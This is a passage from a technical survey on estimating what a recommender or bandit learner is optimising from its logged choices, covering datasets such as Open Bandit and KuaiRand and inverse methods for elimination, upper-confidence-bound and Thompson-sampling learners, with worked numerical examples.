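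Kuaishou withheld the probability of an insertion to avoid revealing details of its recommendation strategy. The insertions are still usable because, once the app had decided to insert a video, all 7,583 were equally likely to be chosen. The dataset includes no propensities for the normal recommendations.

Recording where each item appeared on the screen prevents a different error, which is attributing clicks to an item's appeal when people clicked because it was prominent. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) tested whether position affects clicks, using Open Bandit impressions in which items were placed at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. Position affected clicks in the men's campaign (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87).

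The effect for men was tiny, with a correlation-like effect size of 0.004, or a difference in click rate of less than a tenth of a percentage point between any two positions. It was detectable in only about half of random samples of 100,000 impressions. (The paper gives a click rate of about 0.05%, a tenth of the rate that Saito and colleagues report, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point.) However, three items side by side are an easy case, so the result doesn't justify ignoring position in a long feed. KuaiRand doesn't record position for either the random or the normal videos, so an observer using it has to ignore position.

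### Time stamps, policy updates and changing rewards

In the eight-round example, the estimated gap between news and football depended on the order of the learner's choices, which a log that gave only the date would have lost. How precise the time stamps need to be depends on how often the learner updates. Kim (2026), in *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling*, points out that textbook bandits revise their estimates after every response, while online services often do so daily or weekly. If a learner updates once a day, the order of impressions within the day matters little, but the observer still needs to know when the responses reached the learner. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, a learner whose rewards arrived 14 days late learned nothing for the first 14 days and hadn't settled on a good policy after 60 days. An observer who assumed immediate feedback could mistake this delay for indifference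 between the items.

The dates of policy updates help an observer distinguish learning from changes that engineers made. Neither Open Bandit nor KuaiRand has a field for these dates, but Open Bandit's propensities can reveal them. Its sampler ignores user features, so the probability of a given item appearing in a given position should change only when the sampler's settings change. If the logged probabilities are constant apart from simulation noise, the policy was fixed, and if they jump, the jumps mark the updates. It makes sense to check this before studying learning in the dataset, because a fixed policy doesn't learn.

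KuaiRand also combines data from 15 policies, one for each setting in which Kuaishou recommends videos. Gao and colleagues say that each setting has its own rules and objectives, so an observer should analyse each one separately.

The rewards can also change. Kim examined Open Bandit's random impressions in the first position of the all-items campaign, which included 458,005 impressions and 1,622 clicks. Kim separated each day's overall click level from the appeal of each item relative to the others, measuring both in log-odds. After allowing for chance, the standard deviation within the week was 0.347 for relative appeal and 0.236 for the overall level. An increase of 0.347 multiplies the odds of a click by about 1.4.

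This evidence is weak. With 80 items over seven days, each item received about three clicks a day. The chance error in a log-odds estimate based on three clicks is around 0.58, which is larger than the variation Kim reports, so the result depends heavily on the correction for chance. We also can't tell from the log whether a change came from an item's appeal, from who visited, or from what appeared beside it. In A/B tests at ASOS, another fashion retailer, Kim found the opposite pattern, with the overall level moving far more than the difference between versions of the service.

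An observer shouldn't assume that each item in Open Bandit had a fixed reward all week. Under that assumption, a sampler that adjusted correctly to a change in demand would appear to be exploring or learning slowly.

### A slice of randomly chosen items

Randomly chosen recommendations show how users respond to items when the system hasn't selected the audience, but inferring the system's objective requires records of its own choices. Yahoo's R6 news logs, which Gao and colleagues include in their comparison of datasets, contain about 74 million impressions, all from a random policy. An observer can use them to measure the appeal of news stories but not to infer what Yahoo's recommender was built to achieve.

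KuaiRand records responses to both normal impressions and random insertions. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to test a common shortcut. Analysts often average the responses to each content category in a normal log and treat the averages as properties of the categories themselves. The paper compares these averages with those from random insertions, using the same 12,472 users, 5,486 videos and 17 days in both logs. This left 180,645 normal impressions and 467,919 random ones across 38 categories. The outcome was the share of a video watched, capped at 100%.

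Users watched 33.6% of a normally recommended video on average, but only 13.3% of a random one. Category averages differed between the two logs by an average of 19.4 percentage points. Most of this was an overall difference in level, without which the average gap was 4.9 points. The categories ranked similarly in both logs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten in common. For clicks, the rank correlation was only 0.44.

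Zhang and colleagues then divided the 19.4-point gap into two parts. About 73% came from users watching the same videos for longer when the app recommended them normally. The other 27% came from the app showing a different mix of videos within each category. The two parts of the 4.9-point gap were about equal.

This could reverse a conclusion about a platform's objective. In the earlier example of a mixed objective, watch time could not be the system's only objective, because always showing news would have earned 5.5 minutes per impression instead of 5. But suppose the 5.5 minutes came from news videos shown to people the system predicted would like news. If randomly inserted news videos averaged only 4 minutes across all users, always showing news would have reduced watch time, and watch time could be the system's only objective.

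A small random slice can help correct a much larger log. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the normal and random averages for each category from 22 to 30 April, then subtracted it from the normal averages for 1 to 8 May. The average error fell from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5. Subtracting the same figure from every category instead reduced it to 5.3. The test covers only one app and the week that followed, so the correction may not last longer or work elsewhere.

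The matching was also loose, because a user in both logs didn't necessarily see the same video twice, and the impressions could differ in position, time of day or the user's mood. The researchers required users to have seen at least five categories in normal recommendations, which excluded about half of the otherwise eligible users. A model predicted the category labels.

The random pool limits which objectives an observer can test. Gao and colleagues removed advertisements from it, and all twelve responses describe what users did. So if part of the app's reward was advertising revenue, KuaiRand can't show what the app would have earned from a different choice.

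### The features the system saw

If the log lacks a feature that the system used, an observer may attribute that feature's effect to another one. For example, if an app recommends local news by location and the log contains only language, the app will appear to match news to language. An observer may also wrongly assume that the system used every feature in the log. KuaiRand provides 30 user features and 62 video features, but Gao and colleagues collected them to help others train models and don't say which ones Kuaishou's 15 policies used.

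Open Bandit is simpler because its sampler's rule is public. Each row includes user features, such as age and gender in scrambled form, and the item's price, brand and category are also available. The sampler used none of these and chose items based on its record of clicks on each one. Its reward did not include price, so if it showed expensive coats more often, it did so because people had clicked on them.

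## Estimating rewards when the learning algorithm is known

An observer who knows exactly how a system learns can estimate the size of its reward gaps from its choices alone. Guo and colleagues showed how to do this in 2022 for two families of algorithm, successive elimination and upper confidence bounds. Both attach a *confidence width* to each item's average reward, a margin for how far that average may be from the truth. In the standard versions the width is

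√(2 log T / n)

where T is the number of rounds in the run and n is the number of times the learner has shown the item so far. The observer can count n from the log and so calculate every width without seeing any rewards. The estimators then look for the moment when a width tipped the learner's decision.

### Successive elimination

A successive elimination learner starts with every item and shows each remaining item once per cycle. After each cycle, it permanently drops any item whose average plus its width is no higher than the best average minus the best item's width. The remaining items have all appeared equally often, so their widths are equal, and the learner drops an item when its average is at least two widths below the best.

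Suppose a learner has 10,000 rounds and three videos, on gardening, chess and travel, and its reward is the share of the video watched. It drops chess after showing it 400 times. The width at that point is √(2 × 9.21 / 400), or 0.215, so the observer estimates that chess is 0.43 behind the best video. The learner drops travel after 1,600 showings and shows only gardening from then on. The width when it drops travel is 0.107, so the observer estimates that travel is 0.21 behind.

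The estimate works because the learner's behaviour changed between two almost identical situations. After 399 cycles the learner had not dropped chess, so the gap between chess's average and the best was less than 0.4297. After 400 cycles it dropped chess, so the gap was at least 0.4292. One more viewing of each video can't have changed the gap by more than 0.005, so the learner's estimate of the gap when it dropped chess must have been between 0.429 and 0.435. Neither inequality would be much use alone, because every video the learner hasn't dropped satisfies the first, including the best one, and a video that nobody watches for more than a second would satisfy the second.

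The elimination rule sets a constant of 2√2 for converting each item's showings into a gap, so the observer doesn't have to guess it.

If the log ends before the learner drops an item, the observer gets only an upper limit on the difference between the learner's averages. In the earlier example, news was 0.1 behind cooking, and an elimination learner would need to show each about 7,400 times to separate them. A log of 10,000 rounds would end with about 4,800 showings of each, and the observer could say only that the averages differed by less than about 0.12.

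### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound learner never rules out an item. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, called the width, to each item's estimated reward, so a poor item can return whenever its competitors' widths have shrunk enough. The observer first assumes that the item shown most often is the best. For each other item, the observer then finds the last time the learner showed it and later went back to the best one. The estimated gap in reward between the two items is the inferior item's width at that moment minus the best item's width.

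For example, a learner might choose among a handful of videos, where a drama is the best and several others are nearly as good. Near the end of a 10,000-round log, it shows a cartoon for the last time and then returns to the drama. Before this switch, it had shown the cartoon 100 times and the drama 2,500 times. Their confidence widths were 0.43 and 0.09, so the estimated gap between their mean rewards is the difference, 0.34.

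Two inequalities again bound the gap between the averages. When the learner chose the cartoon, the cartoon's average plus 0.429 was at least as high as the drama's average plus 0.086, so the drama's average was at most 0.343 higher. When the learner went back to the drama, the cartoon's width had shrunk to 0.427, so the drama's average must have been at least 0.341 higher. In between, the drama's average and width didn't change, because the learner hadn't shown it, and the cartoon's average could have moved by only about 0.01. The learner's estimated gap on returning to the drama was therefore between 0.341 and 0.353. The same reasoning gave a range of 0.29 to 0.42 for news and football in the eight-round example, where each viewing changed the widths much more.

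This calculation subtracts the widths, whereas the one for elimination adds them, because the two algorithms make different comparisons. Elimination compares the top of one item's range with the bottom of another's. An upper confidence bound learner compares the tops of both ranges, so part of the uncertainty cancels out. An observer who applied the elimination formula to the cartoon would double its width and get a gap of 0.86 instead of 0.34.

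### How accurate the estimates are

Most of the error comes from the learner's own averages. After 400 viewings each of chess and gardening, the difference between their averages has a standard error of up to 0.035, several times the width of the range from 0.429 to 0.435. Travel lasted longer, so the standard error for its gap is smaller, at up to 0.018. In both cases this is about 8% of the gap. (These figures ignore a small bias that arises because the learner's results determine when it stops showing an item.)

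Guo and colleagues prove that, for both algorithms, the expected error in an item's estimated reward is at most

C × √(log(n√K) / n)

where n is now the expected number of showings of that item over the whole log, K is the number of items and C is a fixed constant that they don't calculate. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the lower bound that applies to every method. An observer who could see the rewards and average them would have an error of around 1/√n, so hiding the rewards from the observer makes surprisingly little difference.

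The hardest part of the proof for upper confidence bounds is showing that both items have appeared often enough by the last switch for their averages to be reliable. The proof handles the inferior item by contradiction. The best item fills most of a long log, so the learner must show it at least once between the halfway and three-quarter points. If the inferior item had appeared only a few times by the end of that period, its large confidence width would have kept its score highest throughout, and the learner would not have shown the best item in that period.

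The theorem applies only if the log is long enough, with T at least 64 log T multiplied by the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior items. With gaps of 0.43 and 0.21, that means about 17,000 rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover the 10,000-round gardening example. With 3,000 items each 0.43 behind the best, it would mean about 17 million. The theorem doesn't cover the drama example either, because the drama fills only a quarter of the log. The two inequalities still hold there, but another video might be the true best, and the estimate would then be only the cartoon's gap from the drama.

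Guo and colleagues increase the learner's exploration by replacing log T in the width with (T^α − 1)/α, where α is an adjustable setting. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.25, this term is 36 instead of 9.2, which roughly doubles the widths and makes the learner show inferior items about four times as often. Petriconi and colleagues point out that the error shrinks quickly as the interaction log gets longer only if exploration is increased in this way.

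### When the observer doesn't know the width's constant

An observer who knows that the width shrinks as 1/√n, but not the multiplier c, can estimate only the ratios of the gaps. The estimated gap is 2c/√400 for chess and 2c/√1,600 for travel, so chess is twice as far behind as travel for any value of c.

With upper confidence bounds, the observer can also infer only the relative sizes of the gaps if c is unknown. The cartoon's gap is c × (1/√100 − 1/√2,500), or 0.08c. If the learner last switched away from a quiz show after showing it 400 times, when it had still shown the drama about 2,500 times, the quiz show's gap is 0.03c. The observer can conclude that the cartoon's gap is about 2.7 times the quiz show's, but not whether the cartoon's gap is 0.34 or 0.17. Knowing one gap from another source would determine c, and so all the other gaps.

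Engineers do change this constant. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the usual √2 with five times the standard deviation of the rewards, which came to about 0.67. An observer who applied the textbook formula to that log would overestimate every gap by a factor of 2.1.

### Experiments with simulated learners

Guo and colleagues first simulated a choice between two items with average rewards of 1 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. They ran an upper confidence bound learner 100 times, with α at 0.15 and 0.25 and logs of 500 to 5,000 rounds. The squared error of the estimates was close to inversely proportional to the learner's regret. The results for the two values of α fell on almost the same line when plotted against regret. Simulations of successive elimination gave similar results.

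In another 100 runs, the learner chose among four items worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The errors were largest for the worst items, which the learner showed least. This is a problem for anyone investigating what a platform suppresses, because those are the items they are most interested in.

The battery-charging study used more realistic rewards. Each arm was a charging protocol, and the reward was the battery's lifetime. The researchers chose 20 protocols to represent the range of lifetimes at high temperature, from 573 to 1,208 charging cycles. They drew the rewards from distributions fitted to real experiments and physical simulations. Over 250 runs with α = 0.25, the estimates for three randomly selected protocols improved as the log grew. In a smaller test with four protocols, the researchers tracked one that gave about the same battery lifetime at high and low temperatures. This lifetime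 was easier to estimate at low temperature, where it was closer to the best protocol's lifetime and the learner used the protocol more.

A further test used data on fruit-fly genes and influenza. Increasing the number of arms, K, from 100 to 400 barely changed the error for the one gene the researchers tracked. The formula predicts this because K appears only inside the logarithm.

These results support the mathematics but provide little evidence about deployed systems, because the researchers ran every learner themselves and gave the observer each learner's exact formula.

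*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to learners that describe items by their features, so that a result for one film also changes the estimates for similar films. The paper's learner drops items only at the end of a phase, and it halves the threshold for dropping them each phase. The phase in which an item is dropped therefore reveals its gap, the difference between its reward and the best item's, only to within about a factor of two. For example, an item dropped in the third phase has a gap of roughly 0.25 to 0.5. The observer estimates the feature weights using only items dropped in the last phase, when the gaps are so small that a factor of two matters little.

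Guha and colleagues tested this on simulated recommenders built from MovieLens film ratings and Amazon music reviews, averaging each result over ten users. With two features, the relative error in the observer's estimated weights was 29% for films and 13% for music. With eight, it was 50% and 40%. The learner's own estimates were far more accurate with two features, but with eight they were off by 46% and 59%, so for music they were less accurate than the observer's. Guha and colleagues describe their reliance on this one algorithm as a fundamental limitation.

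### Why the method fails on a real recommender

A platform's algorithm may well belong to neither family. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, McInerney and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Netflix and Columbia, reports that production recommenders often explore in simpler ways. One is explore-then-commit, which reveals nothing about the gaps. Another is *epsilon-greedy*, in which the system shows random items to a fixed share of users and the item with the highest estimate to everyone else.

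An observer who assumes a system uses upper confidence bounds could badly misestimate its rewards if it actually uses epsilon-greedy. Suppose the system has ten items, picks at random in 5% of 10,000 rounds and finds the best item almost immediately. Each inferior item appears about 50 times, regardless of its reward. The observer's formula then puts all nine about 0.56 below the best item, whether the true gaps are 0.01 or 0.9. The nearly identical counts should make the observer suspicious, but the calculation itself would not reveal the error. A Thompson sampler breaks the two inequalities in another way, because it may switch items by chance, and inferring its estimates takes a different method.

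A changing catalogue also causes mistakes. If a video's licence expires after its 400th showing, the video disappears just as chess did, and the elimination formula gives it a gap of 0.43 even if it was the best one available.

New items can also disrupt the counts for old ones. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the games platform Roblox that chooses which thumbnail to show for a game. Under its production rules, adding a thumbnail erased the learner's history for all the existing ones. The system is a Thompson sampler, but a reset would also distort an observer's estimates for an elimination learner. Suppose the reset came after 1,200 showings of an item and the learner dropped the item 400 showings later. An observer who counted all 1,600 would estimate a gap of 0.21, although the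 learner had acted on a gap of 0.43.

Zhao and colleagues tested a replacement that keeps the history but gives each new thumbnail a starting estimate chosen so that the thumbnail beats the current best with a set probability, such as 3%. A new thumbnail's early showings then reflect that setting and provide no information about its reward.

The estimators also assume that the learner updates after every result, but at Roblox updates often come two to eight hours apart. Che and colleagues describe daily updates and new releases that matter for only one or two weeks, so each release gets at most 14 updates. Suppose an elimination learner with the same widths checks its averages only every 400 cycles and drops an item at the second check. The item was less than 0.43 behind at the first check and at least 0.30 behind at the second. Even if the averages hardly moved between the checks, this range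 is more than 20 times as wide as the one for chess.

Results can also arrive late. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) models a recommender that makes a large batch of choices each day and learns the outcomes over the following days. If a learner has shown an item 400 times but received only 300 results, it uses a confidence width of 0.25, while an observer counting impressions calculates 0.21. For an elimination learner, the observer would estimate the gap as 0.43 instead of about 0.50.

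An observer who doesn't know the algorithm can still learn from a long log. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, discard the early rounds, which Guo and colleagues rely on, and fit a rule that reproduces the learner's later choices. They assume that each situation has one clearly best item and that, after the cut-off, the learner picks it more than half the time. Under these assumptions, the reward lost by following the fitted rule shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the length of the log. The method doesn't recover the rewards. For the learner with three videos and no information about its users, the fitted rule would be to show gardening every time.

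## Estimating a randomised system's beliefs from how often it picks each item

A Thompson sampler may switch items purely by chance, so an observer can learn very little from when it switches. The share of impressions each item gets is more useful. If the sampler shows one video 60% of the time and another 40%, its current reward estimate for the first is slightly higher, and an observer who knows how uncertain the estimates are can calculate the gap. Petriconi and colleagues' iLITE method uses this idea to recover the gaps between the learner's current reward estimates, or beliefs, and doesn't try to find the true rewards.

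### Why the beliefs may be wrong

A learner can act only on its own estimates, so an observer who wants to explain or predict its choices needs to know those estimates, even when unlucky early results have made them wrong.

The system's beliefs can also be wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose an item's true average reward is 0.5, and its first showing earns either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. After a 0.3, the system never shows the item again. After a 0.7, it shows the item so often that its average settles at 0.5. The final estimate is 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.4. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, under certain conditions, a bandit's averages fall below the true values in expectation. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that this result applies only when the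 item and the end date are fixed in advance. If the analyst picks the item because it did well, or the log stops because an item looked good, the bias can be positive.

Even with a conventional margin of error, a system's belief is not a reliable estimate of the true reward. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) simulated a sampler choosing between two equally good items and found that standard confidence intervals around the average rewards it observed contained the true values less often than they should have.

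### From choice probabilities to gaps

For two items, there is an exact formula for the probability that a Thompson sampler with normally distributed beliefs picks one over the other. For more items the calculation becomes hard, because each item's chance of having the highest draw depends on the estimates and uncertainties of all the others. Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*, simplify it by comparing every item with one shared threshold, which stands in for the highest reward among all the items:

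probability of picking a = v((mean of a − threshold) / uncertainty of a)

The mean is the learner's current estimate of the item's reward, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the learner's belief about that reward. The function v rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold is the number that makes all the items' probabilities add up to 1. If v is the standard normal distribution function, the formula gives the probability that the item's reward exceeds the threshold.

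Petriconi and colleagues study a learner that picks items with exactly these probabilities, and reverse the formula. Applying the inverse of v to an item's probability gives (mean − threshold) / uncertainty, and multiplying by the uncertainty gives mean − threshold. The observer does this for two items and subtracts one result from the other, which cancels the threshold and leaves the difference between the two means.

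The observer can calculate the uncertainties without seeing any rewards. If rewards vary normally around their averages and the learner's initial beliefs about the items are independent, then

uncertainty² = 1 / (1 / prior variance + number of showings / noise variance)

The prior variance describes how unsure the learner was about the item at the start, and the noise variance describes how much individual rewards vary. If both are 1, an item the learner has shown 99 times has an uncertainty of 0.1.

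Suppose v is the normal distribution function, two items both have an uncertainty of 0.1, and the learner picks the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 40%. The inverse of v is 0.253 at 60% and −0.253 at 40%. Multiplying these by the uncertainty of 0.1 puts the first item 0.0253 above the threshold and the second 0.0253 below it, so the gap between the items is about 0.051.

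As the learner gains experience, the same gap between its estimates leads it to pick the better item more often. With a gap of 0.1 and uncertainties of 0.1, it picks the better item 69% of the time. Once it has shown both items 2,499 times, the uncertainties are 0.02 and it picks the better item 99.4% of the time, although its estimates haven't changed. The Boltzmann model keeps the sensitivity to reward fixed, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the model would describe exploration only if that sensitivity rose over time.

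### What the observer must know

iLITE needs the learner's choice probabilities, its prior variances and the noise variance, as well as the function v. It doesn't need the prior means, because the learner's current means already include their influence. If the prior treats some items as related, so that a result for one changes the estimate for another, the observer also needs to know those correlations.

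A mistake about the prior matters less over time. Petriconi and colleagues ran simulations with four items in which the observer's prior variance for one item was wrong by a factor of up to four in either direction. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gathered data. They were worst when the mistake was about the best item, which enters every comparison. The uncertainty formula shows why the errors shrink. If the observer assumes a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, the calculated uncertainty is 11% too high after three showings but only 0.4% too high after 99.

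More showings don't correct an observer's mistake about the noise. If the observer assumes a noise standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, they calculate an uncertainty of 0.197 instead of 0.1 after 99 showings, which nearly doubles every estimated gap. With more showings, the error approaches an exact doubling. The ratios between gaps remain about right, as they do for an upper confidence bound learner whose bonus the observer can't measure.

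Clicks cause a further problem because the uncertainty of a click rate depends on the rate itself. After 100 showings, the standard error is about 0.01 for an item with one click and 0.05 for an item with 50. An observer who can't see the clicks can't calculate these uncertainties from the number of showings. Petriconi and colleagues extend the choice rule to other kinds of reward, but recovering the gaps exactly relies on normally distributed rewards.

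### Why near-certain choices reveal little

The table gives the gap an observer would infer between two items that each have an uncertainty of 0.1. The VBOS column uses another version of v, exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)² / 8), from variational Bayesian optimistic sampling. The last column uses the exact formula for a Thompson sampler with two items.

| Probability of the first item | Gap, normal v | Gap, VBOS v | Gap, exact Thompson sampling |
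|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| 60% | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| 98% | 0.411 | 0.721 | 0.290 |
| 99% | 0.465 | 0.962 | 0.329 |

With the normal version, mistaking 60% for 59% changes the gap by 0.005, while mistaking 99% for 98% changes it by 0.054, about ten times as much. With the VBOS version, the second mistake changes the gap about 40 times as much as the first.

For this reason, iLITE uses only what Petriconi and colleagues call *relevant rounds*. In a relevant round, the learner showed an item other than its most-shown one, and both items had at least a set minimum probability of being picked. Raising the minimum makes each estimate more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use. With a minimum of 0.4, the two items must account for at least 80% of the probability, which rarely happens when there are eight items to choose from. The method therefore gives no estimate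 for an item that the system almost never shows.

The rule also affects how to read the paper's main error measure, which averages over the whole log and counts every unused round as zero. If the error is 0.1 in each of 100 relevant rounds and the log has 2,000 rounds, the measure is 0.005. It can fall towards zero just because the learner has stopped exploring. The paper also reports the average over relevant rounds only, which is a better guide to how far to trust an individual estimate.

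For a single relevant round, the error in the gap is at most

(sum of the two uncertainties) × (steepest slope of the inverse of v) × (error in the probabilities)

The slope is taken over the range of probabilities that the minimum allows, widened slightly for estimation error. For the normal version, the slope is 2.5 at a probability of 50%, 3.6 at 20% and about 38 at 1%.

### Estimating the probabilities from batches

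A single choice doesn't reveal the probability behind it. If the log doesn't include propensities, the observer can estimate them most easily when the learner updates only once every n rounds. The learner's probabilities stay fixed within each batch of n rounds, so an item's share of the batch estimates its probability there. Infrequent updates made the gaps harder to estimate for successive elimination, but they help here. Roblox's thumbnail sampler, which goes hours between updates, might suit this approach.

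Petriconi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to bound the mistakes. For K items and B batches, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every estimated share is within

√(log(2KB / δ) / (2n))

of the true probability. With 4 items, 20 batches of 1,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.064. If the two-item example had an error that large, a true probability of 60% could appear as anything from about 54% to 66%, and the inferred gap could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.08 instead of 0.051. This is a cautious limit because it has to cover all 80 shares at once. The standard error of a single 60% share in a batch of 1,000 is only 1.5 percentage points.

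Their guarantee for the gaps also requires the minimum probability for a relevant round to exceed twice this bound. For a log of 20,000 rounds with four items, the requirement depends on the batch size as follows:

| Batch size | Number of batches | Bound on the error | Minimum probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 0.094 | 0.187 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.127 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.086 |

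With larger batches, the learner acts on old estimates for longer, which raises the upper bound on its regret, and the observer gets fewer snapshots of its beliefs. In the bound on the overall error, the error in the probabilities shrinks as 1/√n, but one of the terms it multiplies grows as √n, so their product does not shrink as n grows. The platform decides how often to update, so an outside observer cannot choose the batch size.

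In their batch simulations, Petriconi and colleagues used four items with average rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a noise variance of 1 and the VBOS version of v. They ran the learner 100 times for T = 20,000 rounds with each of the three batch sizes. With larger batches, the method estimated the probabilities better and identified the relevant rounds more accurately. Raising the minimum probability made the inversion more stable but left fewer usable rounds, as expected from the theory. With the exact probabilities, the method would have recovered the learner's gaps almost perfectly, so these experiments measure the error from estimating the probabilities for a learner that follows the assumed formula exactly.

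On a personalised feed, the probabilities differ between users, so the observer has to group impressions from users whom the system treats alike. Suppose a system shows cooking rather than football with probability 90% to half its users and 10% to the other half. The pooled share is 50%, which implies no gap. With uncertainties of 0.1, the actual gap is 0.26 in favour of cooking for the first half and 0.26 in favour of football for the second.

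If the log records propensities, they don't need to be estimated from how often the system picks each item. The Open Bandit Dataset includes them, but its campaigns have so many items that the average item has only a 1% to 3% chance of being shown in a given position. At probabilities this low, small inaccuracies in the simulated propensities would become large errors in the gaps.

### Estimating the probabilities without batches

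When a learner updates after every round, the observer can still estimate its current probabilities from its most recent choices. Petriconi and colleagues tried this with the previous 20, 50 or 100 choices in runs of 20,000 rounds, with two, four and eight items. Using more choices reduces random error but mixes choices made under different beliefs. For a probability of 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 choices and 5 with 100.

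The paper set the minimum probability at 0.2, so an estimate met the stability condition only if its error was below 0.1. When two items are closely matched, an estimate from a window of 20 choices would often have a larger error. The errors generally shrank as the learner's behaviour stabilised, but by then few relevant rounds remained. The paper offers no guarantee for this approach, because the learner's probabilities may change within the window. It suggests modelling how the probabilities change over time, which would combine information from many rounds but require a further assumption about the learner.

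### Learners that only resemble the model

Real systems are unlikely to use the LITE formula exactly, so Petriconi and colleagues extend their bound to other learners using two measures of mismatch. The first is the largest difference between the learner's choice probabilities and those the formula would give after the same history. The second is the largest difference between the two learners' gaps after that history. The extended bound treats the mismatch in probabilities like an estimation error and adds the mismatch in gaps to the result.

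A Thompson sampler with the same prior and the same updates has no mismatch in gaps. For two items, its probabilities differ from those of the normal version by at most 8.3 percentage points. Applying the normal version to a Thompson sampler with two equally uncertain items still overstates every gap by 41%, as the table of gaps shows. An observer who knows there are only two items should use the exact formula instead.

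With more items, the approximation's accuracy varies. Menet and colleagues measured how much probability it assigns to the wrong items. In tests with randomly generated beliefs, the average was 4.7% for the normal version and 9.9% for VBOS. In a harder test, where neighbouring items had related rewards, the figures were 13.7% and 37.0%. The normal version matched Thompson sampling more closely in all five tests, but only VBOS has a proven limit on its regret as a bandit algorithm.

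Petriconi and colleagues then applied the inversion to three algorithms that don't follow the formula. These were Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling, which makes an item less likely to be picked the further its average is below the best and the more evidence there is, and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which adds random noise to each average and picks the highest total. They ran each algorithm 100 times for T = 2,000 rounds, with a minimum probability of 0.4, and gave the observer the exact probabilities. With the VBOS version, the errors were largest for Maillard sampling and smallest for Thompson sampling, for both two and four items. The normal version visibly reduced the errors for Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration with either number of items.

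These results probably overstate how well the method works. The averages include only runs in which the mismatch in probabilities stayed below 0.2, and only three of the Maillard runs with eight items and the normal version qualified. To check this condition, the researchers replayed the reference learner on the same choices and rewards, which an observer without the rewards couldn't do. So the tests show how the inversion performs on learners close enough to the formula, but an outsider can't use them to tell whether a particular platform's learner is close enough.

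### Fitting a learning model when the rewards are visible

Psychologists and neuroscientists face a similar problem when they study how people and animals learn from rewards, except that they usually record the rewards. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, provide a fast way to fit a common model of this learning. After each choice, the learner updates a value for every option:

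new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × β × reward

The learning rate α sets how quickly old rewards lose influence, and β sets how strongly the learner responds to reward. The learner chooses by applying the Boltzmann rule to values that already include β. For example, if α is 0.2, β is 5 and all values start at zero, one reward of 1 raises an option's value to 1. With two options, the learner picks the rewarded one next time with probability 73%.

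The analyst looks for the α and β that make the observed choices most likely. Because of the way past rewards fade, the likelihood can have several peaks, and a search may stop at a low one. In the example, a reward adds 1 to the value at first, then 0.8, then 0.64, shrinking by the same proportion each time. Zhu and colleagues require only that a reward's influence never grow with age or become negative, so a pattern such as 1, 0.9, 0.3 is also possible. This makes the problem *convex*, which means any peak a search finds is the highest one. A second step can then look for the α and β that best match the fitted pattern.

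Tests of the convex method used simulated learners with two and ten options, with 1,000 runs of 200 choices for each setting. In the simplest two-option setting, the fastest version, which uses only the last five rewards, took less than a hundredth of a second per run. A direct search took about 0.4 seconds, and a Monte Carlo method, which tries many parameter values at random, took about 1.4 seconds. With two options, the Monte Carlo method was slightly more accurate than the others. With ten options and a separate learning rate for each, the convex method recovered the choice probabilities less accurately than the other two methods.

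They also fitted the model to 64 sessions with nine mice choosing between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water at a time, and they switched which one once a mouse had collected 75% of the rewards over its last 15 choices. The fast convex version had the highest likelihood, but this is weak evidence that it describes the mice better, because it is looser than the original model and so has more freedom to match the choices it was fitted to. When the second step restored the original model, the fit was slightly worse and comparable to that of the other methods.

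Applied to a recommender, this approach, unlike iLITE, wouldn't require the analyst to know the prior or the noise, or to estimate the choice probabilities in advance, because the model calculates those probabilities from the rewards. But the analyst would have to decide what to enter as the reward. If the system learned from watch time and the analyst entered clicks, the method would still return a learning rate and a value for every item.

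## Estimating the weights a system puts on user and item features

Estimating a separate reward for each item works only if the system shows each item many times, which is impossible with a large catalogue. In the KuaiRand log, the average video appeared in about ten normal recommendations. An observer can learn almost nothing about a video's reward from ten showings to ten different users.

Recommenders face the same shortage of data, and they deal with it by predicting reward from features of the user and the item. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum:

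reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a feature, such as whether a video is about sport, and each w is the weight on that feature. A result for one sports video affects the estimates for all sports videos, and the observer has to recover perhaps 50 weights instead of a separate reward for each of millions of videos.

An observer can estimate a weight from the system's choices only if it affects how candidates compare. The user's age adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so its weight cancels out. Age can affect the choice only in combination with something that differs between items, for example in a feature that multiplies age by whether the video is about sport. The observer also can't separate the weights of features that always occur together. If the live videos in a log are all sports videos, and no other sports videos appear in it, the observer can estimate only the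 sum of the two weights.

### Reconstructing the rewards the learner saw

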